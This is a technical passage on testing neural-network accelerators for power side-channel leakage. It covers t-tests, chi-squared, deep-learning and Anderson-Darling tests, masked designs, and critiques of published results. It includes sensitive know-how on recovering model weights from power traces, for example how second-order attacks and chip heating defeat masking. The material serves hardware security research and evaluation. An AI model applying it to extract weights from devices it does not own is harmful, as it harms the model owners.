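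The choice of pixel matters if the tester wants to know what a thief would gain. The first pixel, in the corner of the image, is always black in MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that Mikulec and colleagues used. Its value is therefore zero in every training example, and training never adjusts its weight. The chip multiplies this weight like any other, so it works well for detecting leakage, but a thief who recovered it would gain nothing that the network learned in training.

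### Differences to expect near the output

Suppose a camera classifies images and makes the label public. The constant input always gives "cat", while random inputs give a mixture of labels. The chip handles the label in its last steps, so it will fail the input test there even if it protects its weights perfectly. AES has the same problem because the encrypted output is public, which is why Goodwill and colleagues counted only leakage from the middle third of the encryption.

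A middle section that is safe to test on its own is harder to find in a neural network than in AES. AES repeats nearly the same operations in every round, often on the same circuit, so a leak in the first round is likely to show up in the middle rounds too. A network's layers have different weights and sizes, and may run different code. A tester who ignored the beginning of the computation would skip the first layer, which is the easiest to attack.

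The tester also has to decide exactly which outputs are public. A device that shows only the winning class still calculates a score for every class, and these scores reveal more about the model than the winning class does. The test should therefore cover all computation up to the point where the chip picks the winner. To avoid detecting a difference that comes only from the public answer, the tester can compare two fixed inputs that the network puts in the same class. In a test of the weights, the tester can check that the random weights leave the answer unchanged.

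Whether a difference in the first layer matters depends on what is being kept secret. A difference caused by the chip loading its input is a privacy leak if the input is a patient's scan, but it reveals nothing new to an attacker who chose the input.

### One neuron, one layer or the whole network

Mikulec and colleagues tested a single neuron, whose computation spans 108,300 samples. The network it comes from has layers of 300, 100 and 10 neurons and needs 266,200 multiply-and-accumulate operations, about 340 times as many as the neuron. At the same rate, a trace of the whole network would have about 37 million samples. Recording 50,000 such traces would take about 35 hours and fill 1.8 terabytes at one byte per sample. If the samples were independent, about 250 of them would exceed the threshold of 4.5 by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the tester would have to raise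 the threshold to about 6.1.

The recording equipment may not allow such long traces. Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, recorded 24,400 samples per run of a tiny network, close to their equipment's memory limit. They analysed only the first 1,000, which contained the multiplication they wanted to attack. This suits an attack on one weight, but a leakage test restricted to those samples would not examine the rest of the network.

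Faster chips finish sooner but need much faster sampling. On the Jetson GPUs, the first layer took only 15 to 40 microseconds, yet each trace had 150,000 samples with 8-bit integers and 400,000 with 16-bit floating point. The timing of the GPU's threads also varies between runs. Horvath and colleagues could align the traces accurately around one operation, but not around many at once. Stretching and compressing the traces to align them throughout weakened the leakage, so they used this method only to find the leaks and attacked the raw traces.

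On the Edge TPU, the operating system and memory traffic disturb the timing in a similar way. Kurian and colleagues aligned each layer separately, using traces of small single-layer models as templates, and reported a separate peak $t$ for each layer. Testing by layer is a reasonable compromise between testing a single neuron and testing the whole network. Testing a neuron alone is good for finding leaks in the arithmetic, because little else is happening on the chip, but it leaves out the movement of data between layers. Testing the whole network includes that movement, but changing one early weight can alter almost everything the chip computes afterwards. The first peak helps to locate the leak, while later peaks may only be consequences of it.

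Traces from spiking networks, whose neurons exchange brief pulses and are mostly idle in between, would be even harder to align. The number and timing of pulses depend on the input, so these networks would probably fail the input test quickly. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026), a survey of hardware for such networks, calls for more side-channel evaluation on real devices. Published TVLA results for spiking networks still seem to be lacking.

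### Floating-point and integer arithmetic

The chip that Fillo and colleagues used has a hardware unit for floating-point arithmetic, but they compiled their program with default settings that bypass it. Instead, a software routine splits each number into its sign, exponent and fraction and processes these with integer instructions. A secret value can therefore leak at several points during one multiplication. Recompiling the program to use the hardware unit may change the leaks completely. A test result applies only to one compiled version of the program, so the tester should report the compiler settings with the result.

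With floating-point inputs, the choice of constant also affects how easy it is to see leaks that depend on the exponent. Half of all random numbers between 0 and 1 lie between 0.5 and 1, and these share the same exponent. A constant of 0.7 has that exponent too, which makes such leaks harder to see. They would be easier to see with a much smaller constant, such as 0.001.

Integers are simpler, but accelerators often combine several in one step. In the Jetson's 8-bit mode, a single instruction multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds the products to a running total. The result can depend on four secret weights, so an attacker may have to guess them together or set some inputs to zero. A weight test that changes only one of the four can still detect a leak, but it does not measure how hard the joint guess would be. The GPU then converts the total to floating point before it adds the bias and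 applies ReLU, so even a network with 8-bit weights needs testing for floating-point leaks.

### Testing random delays

The t-test also works on timings, with one number per run instead of a trace. Breier, Jap and colleagues (2023) used it this way in *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* to evaluate a defence for activation functions. The time an activation function takes can reveal which function a layer uses, so the defence adds a random delay to each calculation. The researchers timed three functions on a 32-bit microcontroller, with and without the delay, using 2,000 random inputs each.

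| Function | Mean time without delay (range), ms | Mean time with delay (range), ms |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.021 (0.021–0.021) | 6.31 (2.69–9.93) |
| Sigmoid | 0.449 (0.392–0.485) | 6.72 (3.11–10.01) |
| Tanh | 0.517 (0.438–0.599) | 6.81 (3.40–9.88) |

For each function, Breier and colleagues then compared 5,000 timings taken with a constant input to 5,000 taken with random inputs. Without the delays, the test detected leakage. With the delays, $t$ stayed between −4.5 and 4.5 for all three functions, and they concluded that the defence hides the timing leakage.

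The description of the delays does not match the measurements. The paper specifies a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 ms and a variance equivalent to a standard deviation of about 3.2 ms. Many of those delays would be negative, which is impossible. The average times also rose by about 6.3 ms, not 0.6 ms, and the measured ranges suggest a standard deviation closer to 1 ms.

5,000 timings per group were too few for a convincing pass with either spread. Without delays, tanh took within about 0.08 ms of its average time for every input. Even if the constant input had been the one with the time furthest from the average, $t$ would have averaged only about 4 with a spread of 1 ms, and 1.3 with a spread of 3.2 ms.

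A more serious problem is that both groups in each test use the same function, although the secret is which function was chosen. The delay adds the same amount to ReLU and tanh on average, so their average times differ by 0.50 ms with or without it. Comparing 5,000 timings of each would give a $t$ of about 25 with a spread of 1 ms, and about 8 with a spread of 3.2 ms. An attacker who had timed both functions on an identical device could therefore tell them apart by averaging. Sigmoid and tanh have closer average times, so separating them would take roughly 9,000 to 86,000 timings of each.

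The delays add relatively little computing time in large layers. Breier and colleagues estimate an increase of between 2.8% and 11% for a neuron with 4,096 inputs. By the same figures, a neuron with 784 inputs takes about 18 ms, so an average delay of 6.3 ms would add about 35%.

### Testing before the chip exists

Designers cannot change a chip's circuits after manufacture, but they can look for leaks beforehand by simulating the design and estimating its power consumption from the number of bits that switch in each clock cycle.

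In *CISELEAKS*, Jayasena, Bachmann and Mishra describe a two-stage procedure for processors with special instructions for cryptography. They simulate each computing unit by itself and test it for leakage. If a unit fails, they test it again in a simulation of the complete processor running suitable software. Seven of eight units still leaked in the complete system. They used a 5% significance level, so a unit without leakage would fail about one test in twenty, far more often than with the usual threshold of 4.5.

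Designers of an NPU could follow the same procedure, testing one multiplier first and then the full array. But a unit that passes alone does not go through the second stage, so the procedure can miss leaks that arise only when units interact, for example when two of them use the same register in turn.

In *SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators*, Nešković, Mulhem and colleagues (2023) examined how accurately an early simulation can estimate an accelerator's power use. They modelled a grid of nine multipliers with 8-bit weights and compared the estimates with those from a much more detailed simulation of the circuit's logic gates. For one multiplier, the correlation reached 0.65, so the simple model explained at most about 42% of the variation. For the whole grid, the ordinary correlation was lower, and the rank correlation, which measures only whether the two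 estimates tend to rise together, was 0.27. Commercial NPUs have far more multipliers, so a model this simple would probably do worse on them. The detailed simulation also only approximates a real chip.

Gate-level simulation is more accurate but slow, and a leakage test needs thousands of runs. *Vogls* (2026) presents an open-source simulator for this purpose. With individual gate delays included, it runs 5.9 times as fast as Icarus Verilog, an established open-source simulator. These delays matter because signals that arrive at slightly different times can make a gate switch more than once in a clock cycle, which uses power that is left out of simpler models.

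Simulated traces also contain no measurement noise unless the designers add it. Without noise, an unmasked design gives an identical trace on every run with the same input and weights, so even a tiny difference between groups can produce a very large $t$. Nešković and colleagues added noise and found that CPA recovered all nine weights when the signal-to-noise ratio was above 4 and none when it was below 3.5, though those limits would shift with more traces. Simulation can show designers which parts of a circuit leak most, but they need the finished chip to measure how much noise an attacker would face.

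## Masked neural networks and their test results

Most of the networks in these tests had no masking, and they failed quickly. A few research groups have built masked networks, and their main evidence that the masking works is usually a passed t-test. Several of these designs come from Anuj Dubey, Aydin Aysu and colleagues at North Carolina State University, with partners at Intel. The designs are meant to protect the weights against an attacker who knows or chooses the inputs, but not to hide the inputs or the layer structure.

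### Splitting the weighted sum

CPA works because an attacker who knows the inputs can predict each product for every candidate weight. A masked chip prevents this by drawing a fresh random number $r_i$ for each input $x_i$ and calculating with the shares $x_i - r_i$ and $r_i$. Since a weighted sum is linear, the chip can process the shares separately:

$$\sum_i w_i x_i = \sum_i w_i (x_i - r_i) + \sum_i w_i r_i$$

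A neuron with inputs 2 and 5 and weights 3 and −1 has a weighted sum of 1. In this example, the chip works modulo 256 and randomly draws the masks 200 and 90.

| | Share $x_i - r_i$ | Share $r_i$ | Both shares added, modulo 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 2 | 58 | 200 | 2 |
| Input 5 | 171 | 90 | 5 |
| Weighted sum | 3 | 254 | 1 |

The chip never calculates the last column, because that would expose the unmasked values.

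The weights are not split. A designer could split them instead of the inputs. Splitting both turns every multiplication into four, since each share of the input must be multiplied by each share of the weight. Dubey and Aysu acknowledge in *A Full-Stack Approach for Side-Channel Secure ML Hardware* that unsplit weights may be vulnerable to template attacks, in which the attacker first studies an identical device. The input test cannot reveal this weakness.

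The wraparound at 256 is essential because it makes the share equally likely to take any value, whatever the input. *MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) used ordinary subtraction, which can give a negative result. If the mask is a random number from 0 to 255, the difference is negative about 21% of the time for a pixel value of 200 and about 80% of the time for a pixel value of 50. The chip then multiplies the difference by a weight of 1 or −1, so the sign bit also depends on the weight.

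### Masking an AND gate

Splitting a number by subtraction is called arithmetic masking. Boolean masking splits single bits with the exclusive-or operation (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 if its two inputs differ. A secret bit $a$ becomes two shares with $a = a_0 \oplus a_1$. The chip can apply XOR to each share separately, but an AND gate needs every combination of shares:

$$a \cdot b = a_0 b_0 \oplus a_0 b_1 \oplus a_1 b_0 \oplus a_1 b_1$$

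Combining these four products would reveal the answer. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) uses a gate that starts from a fresh random bit $r$ and adds the products to it one by one. The gate outputs $r$ as one share and the final sum as the other. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1, with shares $a_0=1$, $a_1=0$, $b_0=0$ and $b_1=1$.

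| Step | Result if $r = 0$ | Result if $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start with $r$ | 0 | 1 |
| XOR with $a_0b_0 = 0$ | 0 | 1 |
| XOR with $a_0b_1 = 1$ | 1 | 0 |
| XOR with $a_1b_0 = 0$ | 1 | 0 |
| XOR with $a_1b_1 = 0$ | 1 | 0 |
| Output shares | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The output shares combine to 1, the correct answer, in both columns. Each intermediate result is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it reveals nothing by itself.

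Real circuits do not follow this order unless the designer enforces it. If $r$ arrives late, the gate may briefly combine $a_0b_0$ with $a_0b_1$ alone. The result is $a_0 \cdot b$, which equals the secret bit $b$ whenever $a_0$ is 1. Engineers call this short-lived wrong signal a glitch. Dubey and colleagues added flip-flops, which store one bit each, to hold signals back until the previous step finishes. Their later designs use domain-oriented masking, in which the gate adds the random bit to each of the two products that mix shares, then stores the results before combining anything.

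At each position, a masked adder adds two bits $a$ and $b$ and a carry $c$. The sum bit is $a \oplus b \oplus c$, which is easy to mask. The new carry is $ab \oplus bc \oplus ca$, which takes three masked AND gates and three random bits. An adder for 20-bit numbers therefore needs 60 random bits per addition. The 2021 network performs about 2.8 million additions to classify one image, so it needs roughly 170 million random bits for them.

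### Why ReLU and the final maximum are expensive

In the worked example, the two weighted sums were 3 and 254, and 254 stands for −2 in signed arithmetic modulo 256. Applying ReLU to each share separately would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3 instead of 1, so the chip has to find the sign of the total without adding the shares.

The sign is the top bit of the total and depends on the carries from all the lower bits. The chip therefore has to convert the arithmetic shares to Boolean ones and run them through a chain or tree of masked AND gates. For ReLU, it then combines the inverted sign bit with each of the other bits, which takes another 14 masked AND gates for a 15-bit number. Finally, it converts the result back to arithmetic shares for the next layer. A binary network needs only the sign, which avoids the extra AND gates. All the North Carolina group's measured designs are binary networks.

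To classify a digit, the chip also has to find the largest of ten scores without revealing any of them. *MaskedNet* avoids adding the shares of a score by rearranging the comparison between scores $a$ and $b$:

$$a_1 + a_2 \ge b_1 + b_2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (a_1 - b_2) + (a_2 - b_1) \ge 0$$

Choosing the class with the highest score also depends on the sign of a sum, so the chip can reuse the circuit for the activation function. The 2021 design subtracts one masked score from another and uses the masked sign to select the larger. It also keeps the index of the leading class masked until the end.

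The chip computes modulo 32,768, so it stores a score of −1 as 32,767, which would rank above a score of 5. The chip therefore looks first for the largest score below half the modulus, where the positive scores are. It looks among the negative scores only if it finds none there.

### Three designs and their overheads

*Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference*, by Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, describes the group's 2023 system, which adds masked neural network instructions to a small processor based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. The table compares this system with the two earlier designs. Lookup tables are the small configurable circuits from which an FPGA builds its logic.

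| | *MaskedNet* | Boolean design, 2021 | RISC-V system, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA | Kintex-7 | Spartan-6 | Spartan-6 |
| Layer sizes | 784, three of 1,024, 10 | 784, three of 1,010, 10 | 64, two of 64, 10 |
| Main test | Correlation attacks | t-test | t-test and correlation attack |
| Traces with masking on | 100,000 | 2 million | 1 million per group in the t-test |
| Result with masking on | Attacks failed | No leakage after the input layer | No leakage after the input layer |
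| Clock cycles, unmasked and masked | 3,192 and 7,248 | 2.85 million and 2.94 million | 4,997 and 10,150 |
| Lookup tables, unmasked and masked | 20,296 and 55,508 | 1,833 and 9,818 | 4,797 for the whole system |

The 2021 design appears to mask the network with almost no delay. A masked addition takes 100 clock cycles, but the chip works on 101 neurons in turn, so the adder is rarely idle. The chip must therefore store 101 unfinished sums, and this storage and its control logic use more than half of the masked design's lookup tables. A faster adder, which calculates carries in parallel, cut the time for each addition to about 30 cycles. The chip then had fewer sums to store, and the overhead in lookup tables fell from 5.4 to 4.7 times the unmasked design.

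### Switching off the random numbers

*MaskedNet* presented the group's first masked design, which the researchers tested with attacks instead of TVLA. They first switched off the random number generator, so the chip still performed every masking step but the masks no longer hid anything. An attack then succeeded with 200 traces, while the same kind of attack failed with 100,000 traces when the generator was on.

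The first result is a positive control. Without it, a bad trigger or a mistake in the analysis could explain why the attack on the masked chip failed. Switching off the generator is better than testing a separate unmasked design, because the circuit and equipment stay the same. However, this control shows only that the researchers could detect the large leak of an unmasked chip. A flaw in the masking might leave a much smaller leak, which they might miss.

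For some parts of the chip, 100,000 traces left little margin. A separate attack on the adders of the unprotected design needed about 45,000 traces to distinguish the correct weights. The smallest correlation an attack can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of traces, so 100,000 traces would miss this leak if the countermeasure had reduced it by just over a third.

The researchers also broke the masked activation function with a second-order attack, using about 3,700 squared traces. They presented this as confirmation that 100,000 traces were enough for the first-order attack. However, it also means that an attacker with the same low-noise board would need only about 3,700 traces to get past the masking. The researchers had left the sign bits unmasked and tried to protect them by keeping power use constant, but the bits became visible after 40,000 traces.

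### Two million traces and an isolated gate

Dubey and colleagues tested the 2021 design using the t-test with one fixed image and random images. $t$ exceeded 4.5 throughout the computation with the generator off, but only near the beginning with it on. They attributed these early high values to the chip loading the pixels.

That explanation is plausible, and the pixels are not secret in their threat model. But an attacker would normally start with the first layer, and the differences caused by the pixels could hide a leak that depends on the weights.

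The paper reports no values above 4.5 in the more than two million clock cycles after the input layer. About 15 should exceed 4.5 by chance, even if each cycle counts as only one independent sample. Noise that persists over many cycles could explain why none do.

One inference took 122 milliseconds and produced 15 million samples. Recording two million traces took a week and filled 28 terabytes, and calculating one plot of $t$ took three days. If the groups were equal in size, the test had a 50% chance of finding a leak with a standardised difference of about 0.006 at any one sample.

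A design with two shares should leak at second order, so a second-order test can serve as another positive control. The team tried one on the complete network, but a million traces were not enough to reveal the expected leak, and collecting more would have taken too long. They then built a single masked AND gate and slowed the clock from 24 to 1.5 MHz, but even ten million traces did not reveal its leak. When they ran 32 copies of the gate on the same inputs, 500,000 traces showed clear second-order leakage and no first-order leakage.

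If the power use of the copies adds up, the signal becomes 32 times as strong. The second-order test squares the signal, and the required number of traces falls with the square of the difference, so detection needs up to $32^4$, or about a million, times fewer traces. The experiment is therefore a good check of the gate and the measuring equipment, but it provides little evidence about the complete network, where different circuits may combine shares by accident.

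Dubey and colleagues also tried a smaller gate that fits into one lookup table. Its first-order leakage became visible after about 270,000 traces, because glitches inside the table can combine the shares. With this gate, the complete design needed only about a third as much logic, and they suggest that it might be secure enough. They argue that an attacker can extract similar networks mathematically with a few million queries, so stronger protection against side channels would be wasted. That argument holds only if the product answers millions of queries in enough detail for the mathematical attack.

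### Unmasking one layer at a time

The RISC-V system allowed a more precise control because the programmer can switch masking on or off for each layer. Dubey and colleagues tested the network fully unmasked, fully masked, with only the second hidden layer unmasked, and with only the output layer unmasked. Apart from the input layer, $t$ exceeded 4.5 only where masking was off. This shows more directly than unmasking the whole network that the equipment could detect an unmasked layer at that point in the trace.

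The input layer failed the test again. This time, the researchers repeated the experiment with shares that the chip had prepared and stored beforehand, and they report that this confirmed pixel loading as the cause. This makes their explanation more convincing than it was in the 2021 paper.

They also ran a correlation attack on the activation function. It succeeded after 6,000 traces on the unmasked network and failed with a million on the masked one. The paper claims that a clean t-test rules out such attacks, which is too strong because an attacker can choose inputs that make one weight easy to isolate. In their own attack, the researchers set all but eight pixels to zero, which reduced the number of candidates from $2^{64}$ to 256.

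Masking doubled the number of clock cycles, partly because unmasked layers use both halves of the circuit to calculate twice as fast. A developer can therefore save time by leaving some layers unmasked, such as those copied from a public model. The paper compares this to masking only the first and last rounds of AES. Relying on that comparison is risky for private layers, because AES derives all its round keys from one key, while each layer of a network has its own secret weights. An attacker who learns the inputs to an unmasked layer can attack its weights directly.

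### What the tests left out

All three studies varied only the inputs, so they did not examine how the chip loads its weights. They measured power but not electromagnetic emissions. The networks were binary and had no convolutional layers. The 2023 paper proposes masked circuits for 8-bit weights, ReLU and max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small region), but gives no measurements of them.

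Larger networks would have been hard to test because their traces are longer. In the 2021 study, the team tested the complete inference only for the original version. For the version with the faster adder, they recorded the transition from the input layer to the first hidden layer, and the output layer. These recordings cover each type of computation, but they could miss a leak caused by a particular sequence of values elsewhere in the network.

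The designers also tested their own work. *MaskedNet* lists template attacks and attacks that combine many points in time from a single trace as open problems, and the later papers still focus on t-tests and correlation attacks. None of the three reports measurements at different temperatures or supply voltages.

### An independent rebuild that leaked

The same group's ModuloNET, published between the 2021 and 2023 papers, uses modular arithmetic to avoid masked Boolean additions. It uses about 39% fewer lookup tables and flip-flops than the Boolean design and runs at nearly the same speed. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) reports that ModuloNET's designers tested it with up to a million traces.

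In *Bake It Till You Make It* (2024), Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt ModuloNET from its published description, using a smaller network with 100 inputs and 64 neurons per hidden layer. This version failed the t-test with only 100,000 traces. They then used VERICA, a program that checks circuit designs for leaks, to look for the cause.

The fault was in the conversion from Boolean to arithmetic shares. Each neuron's output consists of two one-bit shares, which the chip has to extend to 15 bits with random numbers. In the published diagram, the chip stores the single bits and extends them after reading them back. Analysis with VERICA showed that a glitch could expose both shares at that point. When Mehta and colleagues moved the extension before the storage step, the network passed with two million traces. They could not inspect the original code and suspect that its designers had already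 avoided the problem, but a chip built from the published diagram would leak.

The corrected network leaked again when it got hot. Masking assumes that the circuits for different shares do not influence each other's power use. Heat changes how fast gates switch, which can break this assumption. An attacker can heat the chip through its inputs alone, by repeatedly writing images of alternating zeros and ones to its memory. This raised the temperature from about 42 °C to 73 °C, which is still within the chip's operating range. The demonstration was partly artificial, because the researchers added 120 memory blocks to imitate the heating and measured the temperature on a different board.

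The table shows roughly how many traces their correlation attacks needed.

| Condition | Hidden layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Generator off, first-order attack | 230,000 | 70,000 |
| Masked, first-order attack | Failed with 1 million | Failed with 500,000 |
| Masked, second-order attack | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Masked and heated by its own memory, first-order attack | 880,000 | 200,000 |
| Masked and in a heat chamber, first-order attack | 70,000 | 110,000 |

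Heating the chip through its inputs gave the attacker no advantage over an ordinary second-order attack. More worryingly, the second-order attack on the masked hidden layer needed no more traces than the first-order attack on the unmasked one. Masking therefore added almost no protection to that layer against an attacker who squares the traces, even though the design passed a first-order test with two million traces. These counts are only rough guides, since each comes from one attack on one intermediate value. For example, recovering the hidden layer took fewer traces on the hot masked chip than on the cool unmasked one.

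To look for leaks caused by heat, a laboratory could repeat the t-test at both ends of the operating temperature range. It could also choose inputs that keep the memory busy, instead of leaving the chip idle between measurements.

### Software, fabricated chips and more shares

Masking does not require special hardware. *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* presents masked software operations, proves that they remain secure when combined, and reports that they make inference two to five times slower. For a network with 784 inputs and 512 hidden neurons, the software needs nearly 20 million clock cycles on a microcontroller. The designers of the RISC-V system estimate that it would need about 470,000.

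Masked software works best with integers or fixed-point numbers, which have a constant number of digits after the point, because floating-point rounding can destroy the hidden value. For example, if a chip masks 0.001 by subtracting 8 in 16-bit floating point, the result rounds to −8, and adding 8 back gives 0.

Masked networks also exist as custom chips. *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* describes a 28-nanometre chip from MIT that protects both the weights and the inputs. Its form of masking ensures that no block of logic receives all the shares of a value, so a glitch within one block cannot combine them. The designers report security beyond two million traces. Masking increased the chip's area by 64%, far less than on the FPGAs, but multiplied its energy use by 5.5. That would be a serious drawback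 for a battery-powered sensor that runs its network continuously.

The North Carolina group had its own chip made with an older 130-nanometre process. The chips arrived just before Dubey and Aysu published their 2023 overview, so the overview contains no measurements of them.

More shares would make second-order attacks harder, but the computation required rises quickly. A masked AND gate has to combine four products when it uses two shares, nine when it uses three and 16 when it uses four. Dubey and colleagues left designs with more shares to future work and warned that simple extensions of existing masking methods had turned out to contain flaws. There still seem to be no published leakage tests of a neural network built to resist second-order attacks.

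In the meantime, shuffling can make second-order attacks harder with little extra hardware. The 2021 design starts each layer at a random neuron and then proceeds in the usual order, which adds only 16 lookup tables. With 1,024 possible starting points, Dubey and colleagues estimate that an attack needs about a million times as many traces as it would without shuffling. That figure assumes the attacker looks at a single moment in each trace. An attacker who adds up the power at all 1,024 possible moments would need only about a thousand times as many. One who works out where a run started would know the entire order.

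A fully random order would be harder to guess, but the usual algorithm for generating one, Fisher-Yates, can itself leak. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) proposes a version designed to resist side-channel attacks. Mikulec and colleagues included a shuffled network in their leakage tests. Other researchers have tried to avoid the overhead of masking by making the arithmetic slightly inexact, but *Double Strike* (2026) reports breaking such countermeasures.

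## Leakage that a comparison of means misses

Masking makes the average power of two groups of traces equal, and shuffling makes it nearly equal. A chip can therefore pass a first-order t-test even though its power use still depends on its data. Higher-order t-tests help, but each also checks only one property of the readings, such as their variance. Researchers have proposed three tests that compare the readings more completely, and Mikulec and colleagues tried one of them on a shuffled neuron.

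### Equal means, different readings

In this invented example, a tester has three groups of 80 readings, all taken at the same sample position.

| Group | Readings | Mean | Variance | Average fourth power of the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 at 9, 40 at 11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 40 at 8, 40 at 12 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 10 at 8, 60 at 10, 10 at 12 | 10 | 1 | 4 |

A first-order t-test finds no difference between any of these groups. A second-order test separates A from B, because B has a larger spread. It cannot separate A from C, and neither can a third-order test, because both groups are symmetrical. The tester would need a fourth-order test to separate them.

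Yet A and C share no readings, so an attacker could tell them apart from a single trace. If noise blurred every reading by several units, though, the two groups would look almost identical, and a test of the whole distribution would have little advantage over a t-test.

### The chi-squared test

Moradi, Richter and colleagues, in *Leakage Detection with the χ2-Test*, proposed using Pearson's chi-squared test alongside the t-test. The tester sorts the readings at one sample into bins and counts how many from each group fall into each bin. If $F$ is the count in a cell and $E$ the count expected if the groups did not differ, the statistic is

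$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(F-E)^2}{E}$$

Their worked example has 120 readings in one group and 100 in the other.

| | Bin 0 | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 24 | 59 | 28 | 9 |
| Second group | 23 | 57 | 20 | 0 |

Bin 0 holds 47 of the 220 readings, so the first group should have $120 \times 47/220 \approx 25.6$ of them. The contributions from all eight cells add up to 8.64. Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 3.5% of the time. Most of the total comes from bin 3. These groups also have different means, and a t-test on the same numbers gives almost the same probability.

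The result depends on the bins. If the tester compares groups A and B above using one bin for readings below 10 and another for readings above 10, every cell contains 40 readings and $\chi^2$ is zero. With a separate bin for each value, $\chi^2$ is 160. But very narrow bins can hide a small difference. Without a leak, $\chi^2$ averages one less than the number of bins, so extra bins add noise.

Moradi and colleagues suggest using one bin for each of the oscilloscope's levels, which gives 256 bins for an 8-bit instrument, and leaving out the empty ones. This works for single samples, but it would give 65,536 bins for pairs of samples, so they limited the number for pairs to 256.

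In one set of simulations with moderate noise, the t-test needed fewer traces than the chi-squared test for an unmasked value and for two shares, but the chi-squared test was better for four shares handled at the same moment. With three shares, less noise favoured the chi-squared test. When the chip handled the shares at different moments, the t-test was better unless there was very little noise.

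They also measured a three-share implementation of PRESENT, a small cipher, on an FPGA. With five million traces, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance was about $10^{-68}$ for the chi-squared test and $10^{-40}$ for the third-order t-test. The two tests took about the same computing time.

Moradi and colleagues conclude from this that if the chi-squared test finds a leak with fewer traces than the t-test, the chip probably has too little noise for its masking, or glitches are spreading the leak over several orders. If the t-test needs fewer traces, that is weaker evidence that the noise is sufficient, because the chi-squared test also does badly when it has to combine several samples.

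### Training a classifier to find the leak

Moos and colleagues replaced the statistical formula with a neural network, in a method called deep learning leakage assessment (DL-LA). The tester records traces for two constant inputs in random order and trains the network to recognise which input produced each trace. The network then classifies new traces. Without a leak it can only guess, so the number of correct answers out of $M$ follows the same distribution as heads in $M$ coin tosses. The probability of getting at least $s$ right by luck is

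$$P(X \ge s) = \frac{1}{2^M}\sum_{k=s}^{M}\binom{M}{k}$$

The chip fails if the probability of classifying at least as many traces correctly by guessing is below 1 in 100,000. A network that classifies 57 of 76 traces correctly is enough to fail it. A network that is right 51% of the time needs 45,600 traces to reach the same threshold, and one that is right 50.1% of the time needs about 4.5 million.

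The new traces must come equally from both groups, because otherwise a network could be right more than half the time by always giving the more common answer. Moos and colleagues give the example of 50.6% correct answers on 500,000 traces. With equal groups, the probability of scoring this high by chance is about $10^{-17}$. If one group makes up 50.4% of the traces, the probability rises to about 1 in 1,000.

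The network takes the whole trace as input, so it can combine shares that the chip handles at different moments without anyone specifying those moments. Moos and colleagues compared the methods on nine versions of PRESENT. The table shows how many traces each method needed for six of them.

| Device | t-test | Chi-squared test | DL-LA, training only | DL-LA, all traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected FPGA | 40 | 90 | Under 10 | Under 10,010 |
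| FPGA with a randomised clock | 2,000 | 4,900 | 150 | 10,150 |
| Masked FPGA, shares together | 1.1 million | 600,000 | 500,000 | 2 million |
| Masked FPGA, shares in turn | 46.5 million | Over 50 million | 20 million | 25 million |
| Masked custom chip | 8.1 million | 15 million | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Masked software on a microcontroller | 800 | 3,600 | 500 | 80,500 |

Moos and colleagues prefer to count only the training traces, since an attacker would need these to learn the leak. That is reasonable for judging an attacker, but a laboratory has to record all the traces. When all of them are counted, DL-LA needed more than the t-test on four of these six devices. It needed fewer on two difficult ones, the custom chip and the FPGA that handled its shares in turn. For that FPGA and the masked software, the researchers also knew which samples to combine for the older tests, an advantage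 that a laboratory might not have.

DL-LA takes longer than the t-tests. For the masked FPGA with its shares together, the t-tests took about 90 seconds for ten million traces, while DL-LA took 51 minutes for 4.5 million on a graphics processor. DL-LA's results also vary between training runs on the same data, and Moos and colleagues recommend at least 50 passes through the training traces to reduce the risk of missing a leak.

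DL-LA produces one result for the whole trace, which avoids most of the false alarms that come from testing thousands of samples separately. However, Moos and colleagues checked the result after every training pass. If a tester fails the chip when the result crosses the threshold after any of 50 training passes, the risk of a false alarm could be as high as 1 in 2,000 (0.05%), rather than the 1 in 100,000 for a single check. That is still far below the roughly 5% they calculate for a t-test on 5,000 samples.

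All nine devices ran the same cipher, so these results are weak evidence of how well DL-LA would work on neural networks. Trace length would be one difficulty. The longest traces in the study had 200,000 samples, while the complete digit-recognition network that Mikulec's team used would produce about 37 million. The first layer of the proposed classifier has 120 neurons, so it would need more than four billion weights for traces of that length. The tester could cut the traces into sections, but would then have a separate verdict for each section and more chances of a false alarm.

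### The Anderson-Darling test

Mikulec and colleagues wanted to compare whole distributions without bins or training, so they chose the two-sample Anderson-Darling test and called the method Anderson-Darling leakage assessment (ADLA). At each sample position, the tester sorts the readings from both groups into one list. If the groups do not differ, their readings should be evenly mixed throughout the list.

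With $n$ readings in the first group, $m$ in the second and $N = n + m$ in total, let $M_i$ be the number of first-group readings among the $i$ smallest. The statistic is

$$A^2 = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\frac{(M_iN - ni)^2}{i(N-i)}$$

The numerator is zero when the first group has exactly its expected share of the $i$ smallest readings. The denominator is smallest at the two ends of the list, so unusually low and high readings count for more than they would in an unweighted comparison.

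For groups A and B in the first example, the sorted list starts with 40 readings from B, continues with 80 from A and ends with 40 from B. This gives an $A^2$ of about 20, although $t$ is zero. Groups A and C also have a $t$ of zero, but their $A^2$ is about 7.8 and would roughly double with twice as many readings.

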